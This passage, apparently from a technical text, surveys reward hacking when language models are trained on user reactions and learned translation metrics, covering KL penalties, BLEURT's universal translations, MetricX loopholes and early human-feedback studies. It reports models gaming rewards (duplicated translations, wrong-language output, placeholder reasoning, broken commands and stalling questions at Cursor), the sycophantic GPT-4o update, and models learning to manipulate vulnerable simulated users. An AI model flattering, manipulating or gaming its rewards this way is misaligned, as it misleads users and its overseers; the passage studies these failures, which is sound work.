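Taking the maximum makes the estimates too high. Suppose all 20,000 words in the vocabulary have a true value of 1, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then be about 1.4. This estimate is used in the target for the preceding word, so the error spreads backward through the sentence.

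A chatbot that was talking to people would try the overrated word, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate. A fixed log contains reactions only to words that the earlier chatbots wrote in that context, so the estimates for other words are never corrected. Jaques and colleagues tried to counter the overestimation by computing five estimates, each with a random part of the network switched off, and using the lowest. This made little difference to people's ratings.

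### The KL penalty

Their more effective remedy was to penalize the new chatbot for moving away from a pretrained dialogue model. If $\pi$ is the policy in training and $p$ is the pretrained model, the objective to maximize is

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

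The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the pretrained model assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy gives high probability to text that is unlikely under the pretrained model. A larger $c$ gives the reward less weight. For a single choice among complete replies, the best policy chooses reply $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}$.

Suppose a user writes "hey, what's up?" and only three replies are possible. The table uses $c = 2$, as in the study, but the probabilities and rewards are invented. The reward for the third reply is a large overestimate.

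| Reply | Pretrained probability | Estimated reward | Best probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not much, you?" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.767 |
| "i'm so glad to see you" | 0.0999 | 2 | 0.231 |
| "where did you say to me?" | 0.0001 | 6 | 0.002 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would always choose the third reply, which is nonsense. With the penalty, a policy that chose it half the time would gain 6/2 = 3 each time it did so but incur a penalty of log(0.5/0.0001), or about 8.5. The penalty limits the effect of an overestimate but doesn't eliminate it. An estimated reward of about 19 would still make the nonsense reply appear half the time. The penalty restrains the friendly reply much less, because that reply was already fairly probable, and its share more than doubles.

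### Where the penalty came from

Three years earlier, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) had used the same penalty in *Sequence Tutor* to improve computer-generated melodies. They trained a small LSTM on melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated wandered, and 63 percent of their notes were in runs that repeated one note excessively. They wrote rules based on a composition textbook that rewarded melodies for staying in key and repeating short motifs, among other things, and deducted 100 points whenever the model repeated a note excessively.

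Because they knew that such rules could not fully describe good music, they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the new one for diverging from it. Excessive repetition fell to almost zero, and in the two better versions the share of notes in motifs rose from 6 to about 75 percent. A model trained only on the rules drifted so far that the notes it chose had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original network. The paper describes this as essentially random, since there were 38 possible choices at each step.

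In 192 comparisons, listeners preferred all three penalized versions to the original network. These comparisons left out the model trained only on the rules, so they show that the rules helped but not that the penalty did.

KL penalties already existed in control theory, but related methods had penalized divergence from the policy's previous version or from a uniform distribution. *Sequence Tutor* instead penalized divergence from a fixed model trained on real data. MIXER and actor-critic training had used the supervised model mainly as a starting point, which reinforcement learning could then overwrite. Adding cross-entropy to the loss also counters this overwriting, but it requires a reference output for each input. The KL penalty needs only the pretrained model, so it also suits open-domain dialogue.

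### Better than other offline methods, worse than no reinforcement learning

In the 2019 study, 90 people chatted with the new chatbots for at least three turns and gave 718 ratings. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with a larger log of 46,061 pairs, of which 45,179 remained after profanity and invalid messages were removed. In the 2020 study, 80 people chatted for at least six turns, and the main experiment used a simpler network.

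The table shows the sum of five ratings, each from 1 to 7, for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The pretrained model's score for both studies comes from the 2020 paper.

| Training | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning, lowest of five estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Q-learning, choosing among words sampled from the pretrained model | 10.58 | 10.17 |
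| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Same, with a soft maximum in the target | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The penalty made the chatbot more polite and cheerful and its sentences more natural. Without it, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, writing sentences such as "where did you say to me?"

However, none of the trained chatbots came close to the pretrained model in quality ratings. The 2019 paper mentions only in a footnote that the ratings did not improve, but the figures published in 2020 show that they fell by about four points. The largest difference was in diversity, because the trained chatbots repeated themselves more.

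In the 2020 study, users nevertheless responded to the penalized chatbots with more positive sentiment and laughter than to the pretrained model. The reward rose while the ratings fell, which is reward hacking in the strong sense, even though the reward came from real people's behavior. An infinitely strong penalty would have reproduced the pretrained model and its higher ratings. In these experiments, the penalty therefore limited the damage from reinforcement learning, which did not improve the conversations overall.

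### Which reactions tracked the votes

Users could also vote individual replies up or down. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues used these votes to check 30 candidate rewards. Users responded to upvoted replies with more positive sentiment and more laughter. The upvoted replies were also more cheerful, less repetitive and more similar to the user's message. They were not more specific, meaning they did not use rarer words, and they were not associated with longer conversations. The researchers dropped conversation length from the combined reward.

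A signal that correlates with users' votes in logged conversations can still be a poor training target, as SPICE was for captions. The chatbot rewarded only for positive sentiment in its own messages received a total rating of 12.05, the lowest of eight chatbots that were each trained on a single reward. Raters gave it 1.88 for diversity, compared with 4.05 for the pretrained model. The highest total, 15.48, came from penalizing repetition, which does not depend on user reactions.

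Both papers argue that implicit signals work better than votes because users vote too rarely. The 2019 ratings support this: a chatbot trained on user sentiment scored a total of 15.40, and one trained on votes scored 13.00. In 2020 the advantage disappeared, with totals of 14.40 for sentiment and 14.53 for votes.

### Keeping the user talking

A user may keep talking because a reply was interesting, but also because it was confusing or annoying. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested several signals from users' reactions on 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public chatbot run by Meta. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's reaction, generated 20 candidate replies and chose the one the classifier scored highest. They did not use reinforcement learning.

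The second column shows how much more often human raters preferred the new reply than the original chatbot's. A language model was used to label whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90 percent of the time.

| Signal | Lead in preferences (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
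| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User reacted with joy, in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that kept the conversation going made the chatbot more provocative and no more popular. Selecting for long answers gave it the largest lead in preferences but also led to more unfriendly replies, a side effect that overall preference did not show.

### Hearts and farewells

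Rewarding pleasure instead of length can make conversations end too early. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a reply. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7 percent and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. The helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with the small weight and by 16 percent with the larger one. The replies became more cheerful, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.0 and 2.8 percent, and the version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn.

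Only about one message in 1,000 had received a heart, and the reward model treated all the others as negative examples. But, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, users react only if they like a reply and also bother to respond. Suppose users like 80 percent of useful answers and add a heart to one in 1,000 of the ones they like. If they like only 60 percent of farewells but add a heart to three in 1,000 of the ones they like, farewells will receive hearts more than twice as often as useful answers.

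This probably explains the goodbyes. Meta's users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The KL penalty does little to prevent these goodbyes, since the original model already writes friendly farewells.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are explicit, but like a heart, they record whether a user liked a reply at that moment.

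OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The assessment did not isolate the effect of the votes. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of votes as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting harm from that reward.

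In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not help if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people return. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had already become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

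Average satisfaction can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

### Signals closer to usefulness

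Some recent systems base rewards on what users do with the output. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and produces a new version of its model every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the assistant's edits 2.3 percent more often and sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether users keep code is probably a better sign of usefulness than a heart, but the model still learned to exploit the rewards by issuing broken commands that received no negative reward and by putting off edits with unnecessary questions.

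Another approach uses the content of the user's next message without turning it into a score. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compare the probability that a model gives each word of a reply before and after it sees the user's response:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

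Here $x$ is the conversation, $y_i$ is a word of the reply and $o$ is the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets "Yes, water is wet" and complains. Given the complaint, the extra words are less probable, so training lowers their probability and leaves that of "Yes" largely unchanged. This also assigns credit to individual words, which a heart for the whole reply can't do.

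After training on 14,000 logged conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on a test of following instructions. A smaller model improved on both tests but got worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The method could also encourage sycophancy, which none of these benchmarks measures. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the user's hidden reward, so a user who objects to being contradicted could teach the model to agree.

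## Learned quality metrics as rewards

BLEURT and COMET are neural networks that predict how people would rate a translation. They resemble the reward that Böhm and colleagues learned from ratings of summaries, but researchers first used them to compare finished translation systems and only later as training objectives.

### How the metrics learn from ratings

BLEURT starts from BERT, a pretrained language model. As Shu, Yoo and Ha explain in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), it first learns to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, on artificial sentence pairs. It then learns from human ratings of translations entered in WMT, an annual translation competition. The resulting metric takes a translation and its reference and outputs a number. COMET also takes the source sentence and starts from a multilingual model. COMETKiwi, a related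 metric, needs no reference.

These metrics usually match human judgments better than BLEU does because they can detect similar meanings. In one of Shu and colleagues' examples, the reference mentions "recent" scientific achievements. The supervised model wrote "modern" and a model trained with BLEURT wrote "latest", which is closer in meaning, but BLEU gives neither word credit.

But the ratings cover only translations that ordinary systems produced, so the scores may be wrong for the unusual text that reinforcement learning can produce. SPICE had the same weakness in captioning, but its mistakes were easier to predict than a neural metric's because its rules were written down.

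### Higher BLEURT, lower BLEU

Shu and colleagues continued training supervised Transformers with either smoothed BLEU or BLEURT as the reward. For each sentence, they generated ten candidates with beam search and compared the one with the highest reward, $y^+$, with the one with the lowest, $y^-$:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - s_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + s_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the translation model's score for a candidate. The loss is zero once the better candidate scores higher than the other by at least the margin $m$. Using only two candidates saves memory, which matters when both the translation model and the metric are large networks.

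| Source language | Supervised: BLEU | BLEURT | BLEU reward: BLEU | BLEURT | BLEURT reward: BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 0.167 | 30.98 | 0.164 | 28.94 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 0.069 | 34.47 | 0.071 | 34.17 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 0.086 | 35.11 | 0.094 | 33.07 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 0.154 | 28.92 | 0.174 | 20.75 | 0.202 |

For Japanese, using BLEURT as the reward raised BLEURT by 0.048, or 31 percent, and lowered BLEU by eight points. The percentage exaggerates the gain because BLEURT's scale has no natural zero. The gain was only a tenth of the standard deviation of scores for individual translations (0.48).

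The drop in BLEU doesn't prove that the model was hacking the reward. BLEU falls whenever a model chooses different words from the reference, even good ones. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the translation "officers shot the attacker dead" shares only the word "the" with it. To show hacking, one needs evidence that the translations got worse.

Shu and colleagues therefore asked online workers to compare translations of 50 sentences from each of three languages. Three workers judged the translations of each sentence on adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). They mostly relied on the reference, since few could read the source. The table gives the majority votes.

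| | BLEURT-trained model better | Supervised model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| Fluency | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Coverage | 23% | 17% | 60% |

The BLEURT-trained model had better coverage in all three languages. Its adequacy was also better for Russian and slightly better for German, but for Japanese the supervised model led 29 to 26 percent. So the large drop in Japanese BLEU came with no comparable drop in human preference, even though the two models' translations differed by about 12 word edits per sentence.

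The six-point lead in coverage amounts to about nine sentences out of 150 and could easily be due to chance, though Shu and colleagues call it a clear sign of improvement. The model trained on BLEU also beat the supervised model on adequacy, by 26 to 16 percent, so these votes are weak evidence that BLEURT was the better reward.

Shu and colleagues separately read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 similar and 5 worse. They also noticed that changing just a rare surname in a translation could change its BLEURT score considerably.

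### Universal translations

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported a much clearer failure. It applied minimum risk training to translation between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, using BLEU, BLEURT, COMET, BERTScore, BARTScore and UniTE as rewards. BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model computes for the words of the translation and the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that another language model assigns to the text. UniTE resembles COMET and can work with or without the source sentence.

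With the BLEURT reward, the English-German model started to produce the same translation for unrelated sentences. For 689 of 3,003 test sentences, it produced a German text that praises a hotel's location and helpful staff and contains the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit". It produced a nearly identical text for another 386. BLEURT scored the hotel text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations. BLEURT does not take the source sentence as input, so a text that scores well against any reference also scores well as a translation of any sentence.

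BARTScore had universal translations too. A German-English model trained on it often just wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

The table shows how three of the scores changed on English-German when each reward reached its highest value. A fall of more than 100 percent means the score became negative. BLEU is missing because training on it brought no further improvement.

| Reward | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
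|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE without source | −32% | 0% | +3% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −80% | −574% |

The COMET reward lowered BLEU but slightly raised BLEURT, which could simply reflect different wording. With the BLEURT reward, every other metric collapsed. Yan and colleagues concluded that COMET and UniTE may be more robust, but noted that metrics can share flaws this test wouldn't reveal.

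BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English, the only direction Shu and colleagues had tested. It also peaked much sooner there. The peak came after 100 updates from German to English, compared with 5,750 from English to German, so the model had far less time to learn to exploit flaws in the metric.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text partly to the translation data, which contained many hotel reviews and made such sentences easy to generate. They suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias, which would explain the high scores. They blame BARTScore's design, because a metric based on a language model's probabilities can give high scores to predictable text, including repetition. These explanations fit the outputs, but Yan and colleagues inferred them from the data and did not test them by removing the suspected causes.

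Two remedies worked. One was to mix the reward with cross-entropy, giving each about half the weight. The other was to combine BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, because a hotel review that gets a high score from BLEURT still gets a low one from the other metric. With BLEURT alone, the test translations had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to the variety of about 96 different texts used equally often. With either combination, the entropy was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. Combining BLEURT with COMET also raised the COMET score by about 14.5 percent, but there was no human evaluation.

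### Three sources of reward gaming

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, distinguish three ways in which a reward learned from human annotations can give high scores to bad text:

- Annotators make systematic mistakes, for example by approving every long answer.
- A harmless feature happens to occur mostly in good examples, so the reward model treats it as a sign of quality.
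- Some kinds of text are missing from the annotated data, so the reward model has no basis for scoring them.

They demonstrated the effect of annotation mistakes with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid. The classifier learned from 500,000 grids labeled valid and 500,000 labeled invalid. The grids labeled valid included 500 that were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

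The classifier was 99.3 percent accurate on test data from the same source. But when Pang and colleagues then gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. The mislabeled grids made up only 0.05 percent of the data, so errors on them could barely affect its accuracy.

A generator trained with supervised learning completed 74.7 percent of the grids correctly. With reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15 percent of the grids were valid and around 85 percent ended in 7. The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, but Pang and colleagues had chosen its strength to maximize the learned reward, which favored settings that allowed the generator to game that reward.

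They found the other two problems in translation. In one data set, experts had marked individual errors in Chinese-English translations, and 98.3 percent of the ellipses fell outside those errors. A model rewarded for error-free words soon put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run, the model overused "conduct", as in "able to conduct the evidence".

BLEURT failed to penalize repetition in translations of long sentences because its training data contained few examples of it. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations were highly repetitive. For long source sentences, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and those with little repetition 42.3. As training raised the BLEURT score, translations of long sentences became more repetitive, and even a strong KL penalty did not eliminate the problem.

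### Why a related metric is a poor check

Researchers often train on one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* that this offers less protection than it seems to. They left the translation model unchanged, generated 20 candidates for each sentence, and used a metric to choose among them. On English-Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2.

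Choosing outputs with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, a metric based on matching characters, though less than choosing with COMET did. Neural metrics often share training data and network designs, so they can make the same mistakes. COMET scores were also inflated relative to human scores.

For this reason, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favor systems that choose outputs with metrics, and said that a human evaluation would replace it. The tests used to select metrics can be biased too. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that WMT's standard test favors metrics that emphasize adequacy over fluency. A version of COMETKiwi beat a version of MetricX on that test but lost to it when the test was balanced.

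### Language models trained on translation metrics

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models were strong at ranking whole translation systems, but metrics that use a reference did better on individual segments. The segment-level result is more relevant to rewards, which have to score single outputs.

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to reason before translating. They compared BLEU, COMETKiwi and the sum of the two as rewards. The table gives English-Chinese results for the seven-billion-parameter model. None of the rewards included XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET.

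| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

The combined reward even produced a slightly higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone, and the same happened from Chinese to English. In that direction, training on BLEU alone lowered XCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12. With the COMETKiwi reward, BLEU fell by eight points, as it had for Shu and colleagues' Japanese model. Feng and colleagues attribute this drop to freer wording and treat XCOMET as independent confirmation, but XCOMET is closely related to the reward. Their comparison includes no human ratings that could test their explanation.

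They did find that models gamed a simpler reward, which was given for putting the reasoning and the translation in separate labeled parts. Llama models and Tower, a family of translation models, often filled the reasoning part with placeholder text.

Gaming was far more serious in *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with MetricX, used without references, as the reward. The aim was to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from. MetricX does not reliably detect when a translation is in the wrong language. When the task was to translate into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36, close to perfect on MetricX's scale of −25 to 0.

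A small Qwen model exploited another loophole in MetricX, which can also take a reference and reads it after the translation. The model learned to write its translation twice every time, and MetricX treated the second copy as a matching reference.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. A program first identifies the output's language, and a wrong one gets the minimum score of −25. Otherwise the reward is

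$$r = \text{MetricX} + 20 \times F_1$$

where $F_1$ combines the share of output words that have a counterpart in the source with the share of source words that have one in the output. This penalizes both additions and omissions. The table shows the effect on LLaMAX, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters. BLEU is a version designed for many languages, averaged over translation from the seven main test languages.

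| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 |
| With language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 |
| With language check and $F_1$ | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | |

A small KL penalty, active throughout, did not stop the model from switching languages. Even with a penalty for the wrong language, XCOMET scored the version without $F_1$ slightly higher than the complete one (70.84 to 70.25), although the former had a much lower BLEU score. Pombal and colleagues describe this kind of shared blind spot.

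With the repairs, the learned metric produced improvements that people noticed. For Azerbaijani-Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42 percent of cases and the starting model in 24 percent. For English-Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

BLEU has proved useful for evaluating chatbot answers, a task for which it once seemed unsuitable. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether BLEU could predict which of two answers users preferred. With references from five language models, it agreed with users 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for a reward model with eight billion parameters and 65.1 percent for simply choosing the longer answer. The quality of the reference mattered a great deal, since a single reference from a very small model gave only 60.9 percent.

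They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using one reference per prompt. The prompts came from a larger collection in which people had written 45 percent of the references and language models had written most of the others. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
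| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised training on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, and slightly better on Llama. The random reward helped little or did harm, so BLEU's gains differed from those that random rewards had produced in mathematics. The BLEU-trained model also scored higher than the one trained with the reward model on an automatic check of factual claims on two of three data sets, and the two nearly tied on the third.

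Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 answers from the larger Qwen models without knowing which model had written them. Counting ties, one rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of cases and the other in 52.5 percent. The second annotator therefore preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in 47.5 percent of cases. The comparison shows no obvious collapse in quality, but it is too small to establish that the two methods are equally good.

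The BLEU-trained Qwen models started 27 to 52 percent of their answers with "Certainly!" Fewer than 1 percent of the references contain the word, so BLEU can hardly have rewarded it much. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining, since training with the reward model produced "Sure!" even more often. They removed these openers before the human comparison.

### Why BLEU may work better than it did in 2016

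Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The starting model is probably the most important. A pretrained language model already writes fluent sentences, so its samples rarely include the kind of fragments that got undeservedly high ROUGE scores in early summarization work. BLEU is therefore mostly used to compare readable answers, and among these, an answer that matches a good reference often has the right facts or the requested format. In one example, an answer that gave the world population in 2000 as 6.1 billion, like the reference, received a higher BLEU score than one with wrong figures.

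The algorithm is a less convincing explanation. GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt, but minimum risk training already did that in 2015.

The Qwen models also had more to learn than Google's translation model, which had trained to convergence on its references before reinforcement learning began. They had not yet received the usual training in following instructions. Llama had first trained on the full collection of 50,000 prompts, and for it, reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward did slightly worse than further supervised training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had found a similar pattern in translation when they compared new domains with familiar ones.

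Training was also short. At four prompts per update, one pass through 5,000 prompts takes 1,250 updates, which gives the model limited time to find flaws in the reward. Yan and colleagues' English-German model reached its highest BLEURT score, with universal translations, only after 5,750 updates. Nobody has varied these factors separately. BLEU still has clear limits as a reward. It agreed poorly with reward models on mathematical questions, where correct answers can be written in very different ways.

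## From automatic metrics to human feedback

REINFORCE needs only a score for each output, so a person can supply it instead of BLEU. Someone who knows both languages can rate a translation much faster than they can write one. But ratings carry less information than references. With a reference, a program can score 100 candidates for the same sentence, while a user who sees one translation will rate only that one.

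### One rating per translation

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) set up this problem for older translation systems. It kept the expected loss as the objective but had the user evaluate each sampled translation instead of using a fixed reference. Researchers call this bandit learning, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a player sees only the chosen machine's payout. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, compared several objectives for such feedback and got the best results from preferences between pairs of outputs.

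Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended the method to neural translation in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. They trained a French-English model on proceedings of the European Parliament, then adapted it to TED talks and news commentary. The model sampled one translation per sentence and received one score, which they simulated with Google's GLEU metric. When they used a running average of past scores as the baseline, BLEU rose from 24.35 to 30.24 on the talks and from 27.20 to 31.28 on the news. The gain on the news was about two thirds of the gain from supervised training on the references.

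These gains took a lot of feedback. Training went through the 40,000 news sentences about 19 times, which would have required roughly 750,000 ratings from real users. Training on pairwise preferences reached its best score after far fewer examples, but gained at most 1.8 points on the news and 0.3 on the talks. These smaller gains may be due to how Kreutzer and colleagues built the pairs. The second translation contained a word to which the model already assigned a low probability, so the model may have learned little from the comparison.

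### Simulated raters with realistic flaws

Real people are less consistent than GLEU. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, took smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the true quality of a translation and distorted it in three ways before the model received it:

- Coarse ratings: they rounded the score to a few levels, as in a star rating.
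- Noisy ratings: they added random errors, matched to 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had rated. A translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80.
- Biased ratings: they raised the score to a power. A harsh rater with a power of 2 turns 0.3 into 0.09, and a generous one with a power of 0.5 turns it into 0.55.

They first tried Bahdanau and colleagues' critic but got no reasonable results, because it relied on reference translations and per-word rewards, which ratings don't provide. They then sampled translations and used a learned prediction of the final score as the baseline, much as MIXER had, but with a larger network making the prediction.

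With undistorted scores, one pass through the data raised the average sentence score by 2.8 points for German-English and 1.1 for Chinese-English. Rounding the scores to six or more levels did not reduce the gains, and even ratings of only 0 or 1 produced a gain of at least a point. Noise as large as that in crowd workers' ratings reduced the gains by about 30 percent. Most of the biased raters preserved at least 90 percent of the gain, although the harshest reduced it by 35 percent for Chinese-English.

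This robustness makes sense because random errors that average to zero leave the average gradient unchanged, and a baseline corrects for ratings that are too high by a constant amount. Errors that raters share are more dangerous because collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. If most people overrate fluent mistranslations, for example, the model learns to write them. The simulation couldn't test this because it drew the random errors independently.

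### How reliable real ratings are

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) describe the first attempt with real users in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. An e-commerce system did not improve after learning from 148,000 ratings of translated product titles, given on a five-star scale. Simulated ratings had worked on the same data, so Kreutzer et al. suspected that the users' ratings were unreliable.

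Kreutzer et al. (2018) asked 16 people to rate 800 German-English translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others to choose the better translation in 400 pairs. They measured agreement among the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They then trained a reward model on each kind of judgment and used it for reinforcement learning, starting from a translation model with a BLEU score of 27.0.

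| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with TER (lower is better) | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| BLEU after reinforcement learning | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Raters agreed poorly on both tasks. Correcting for each rater's habits, such as avoiding the top of the scale, raised agreement on the five-point ratings to 0.28. The difference in self-agreement between the tasks was not statistically significant.

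However, the small number of human ratings limited the gain far more than their noise did. A reward model trained on BLEU scores for the same 800 translations led to 28.2 BLEU, almost the same as the one trained on human ratings, while unlimited scores from a metric led to 32.5. Some of the 1.1-point gain may also come from BLEU rather than from people, because the reward models trained mostly on 90,000 additional translations that BLEU had scored.

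### Learning the reward from comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied a reward model to a much larger system, OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next token in a large collection of web text. For each input, a person chose the best of four outputs. The reward model learned from these choices with the formula that Böhm and colleagues used for summaries in the same year, extended from two outputs to four. If the chosen output has a reward of 1 and the other three have 0, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.48.

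Ziegler and colleagues preferred having labelers choose among outputs to having them score each one from 1 to 10, because the scores drifted as the model improved and labelers adjusted to the better outputs. The translation raters had judged a fixed set of outputs, so their ratings could not drift for this reason.

Training used PPO with a KL penalty, and 5,000 human choices were enough to change the policy's style. For cheerful story continuations, people preferred the new model to the original in 88 percent of cases. They preferred it in 77 percent of cases to a model trained with rewards from a product-review classifier, a cheaper substitute for human judgment.

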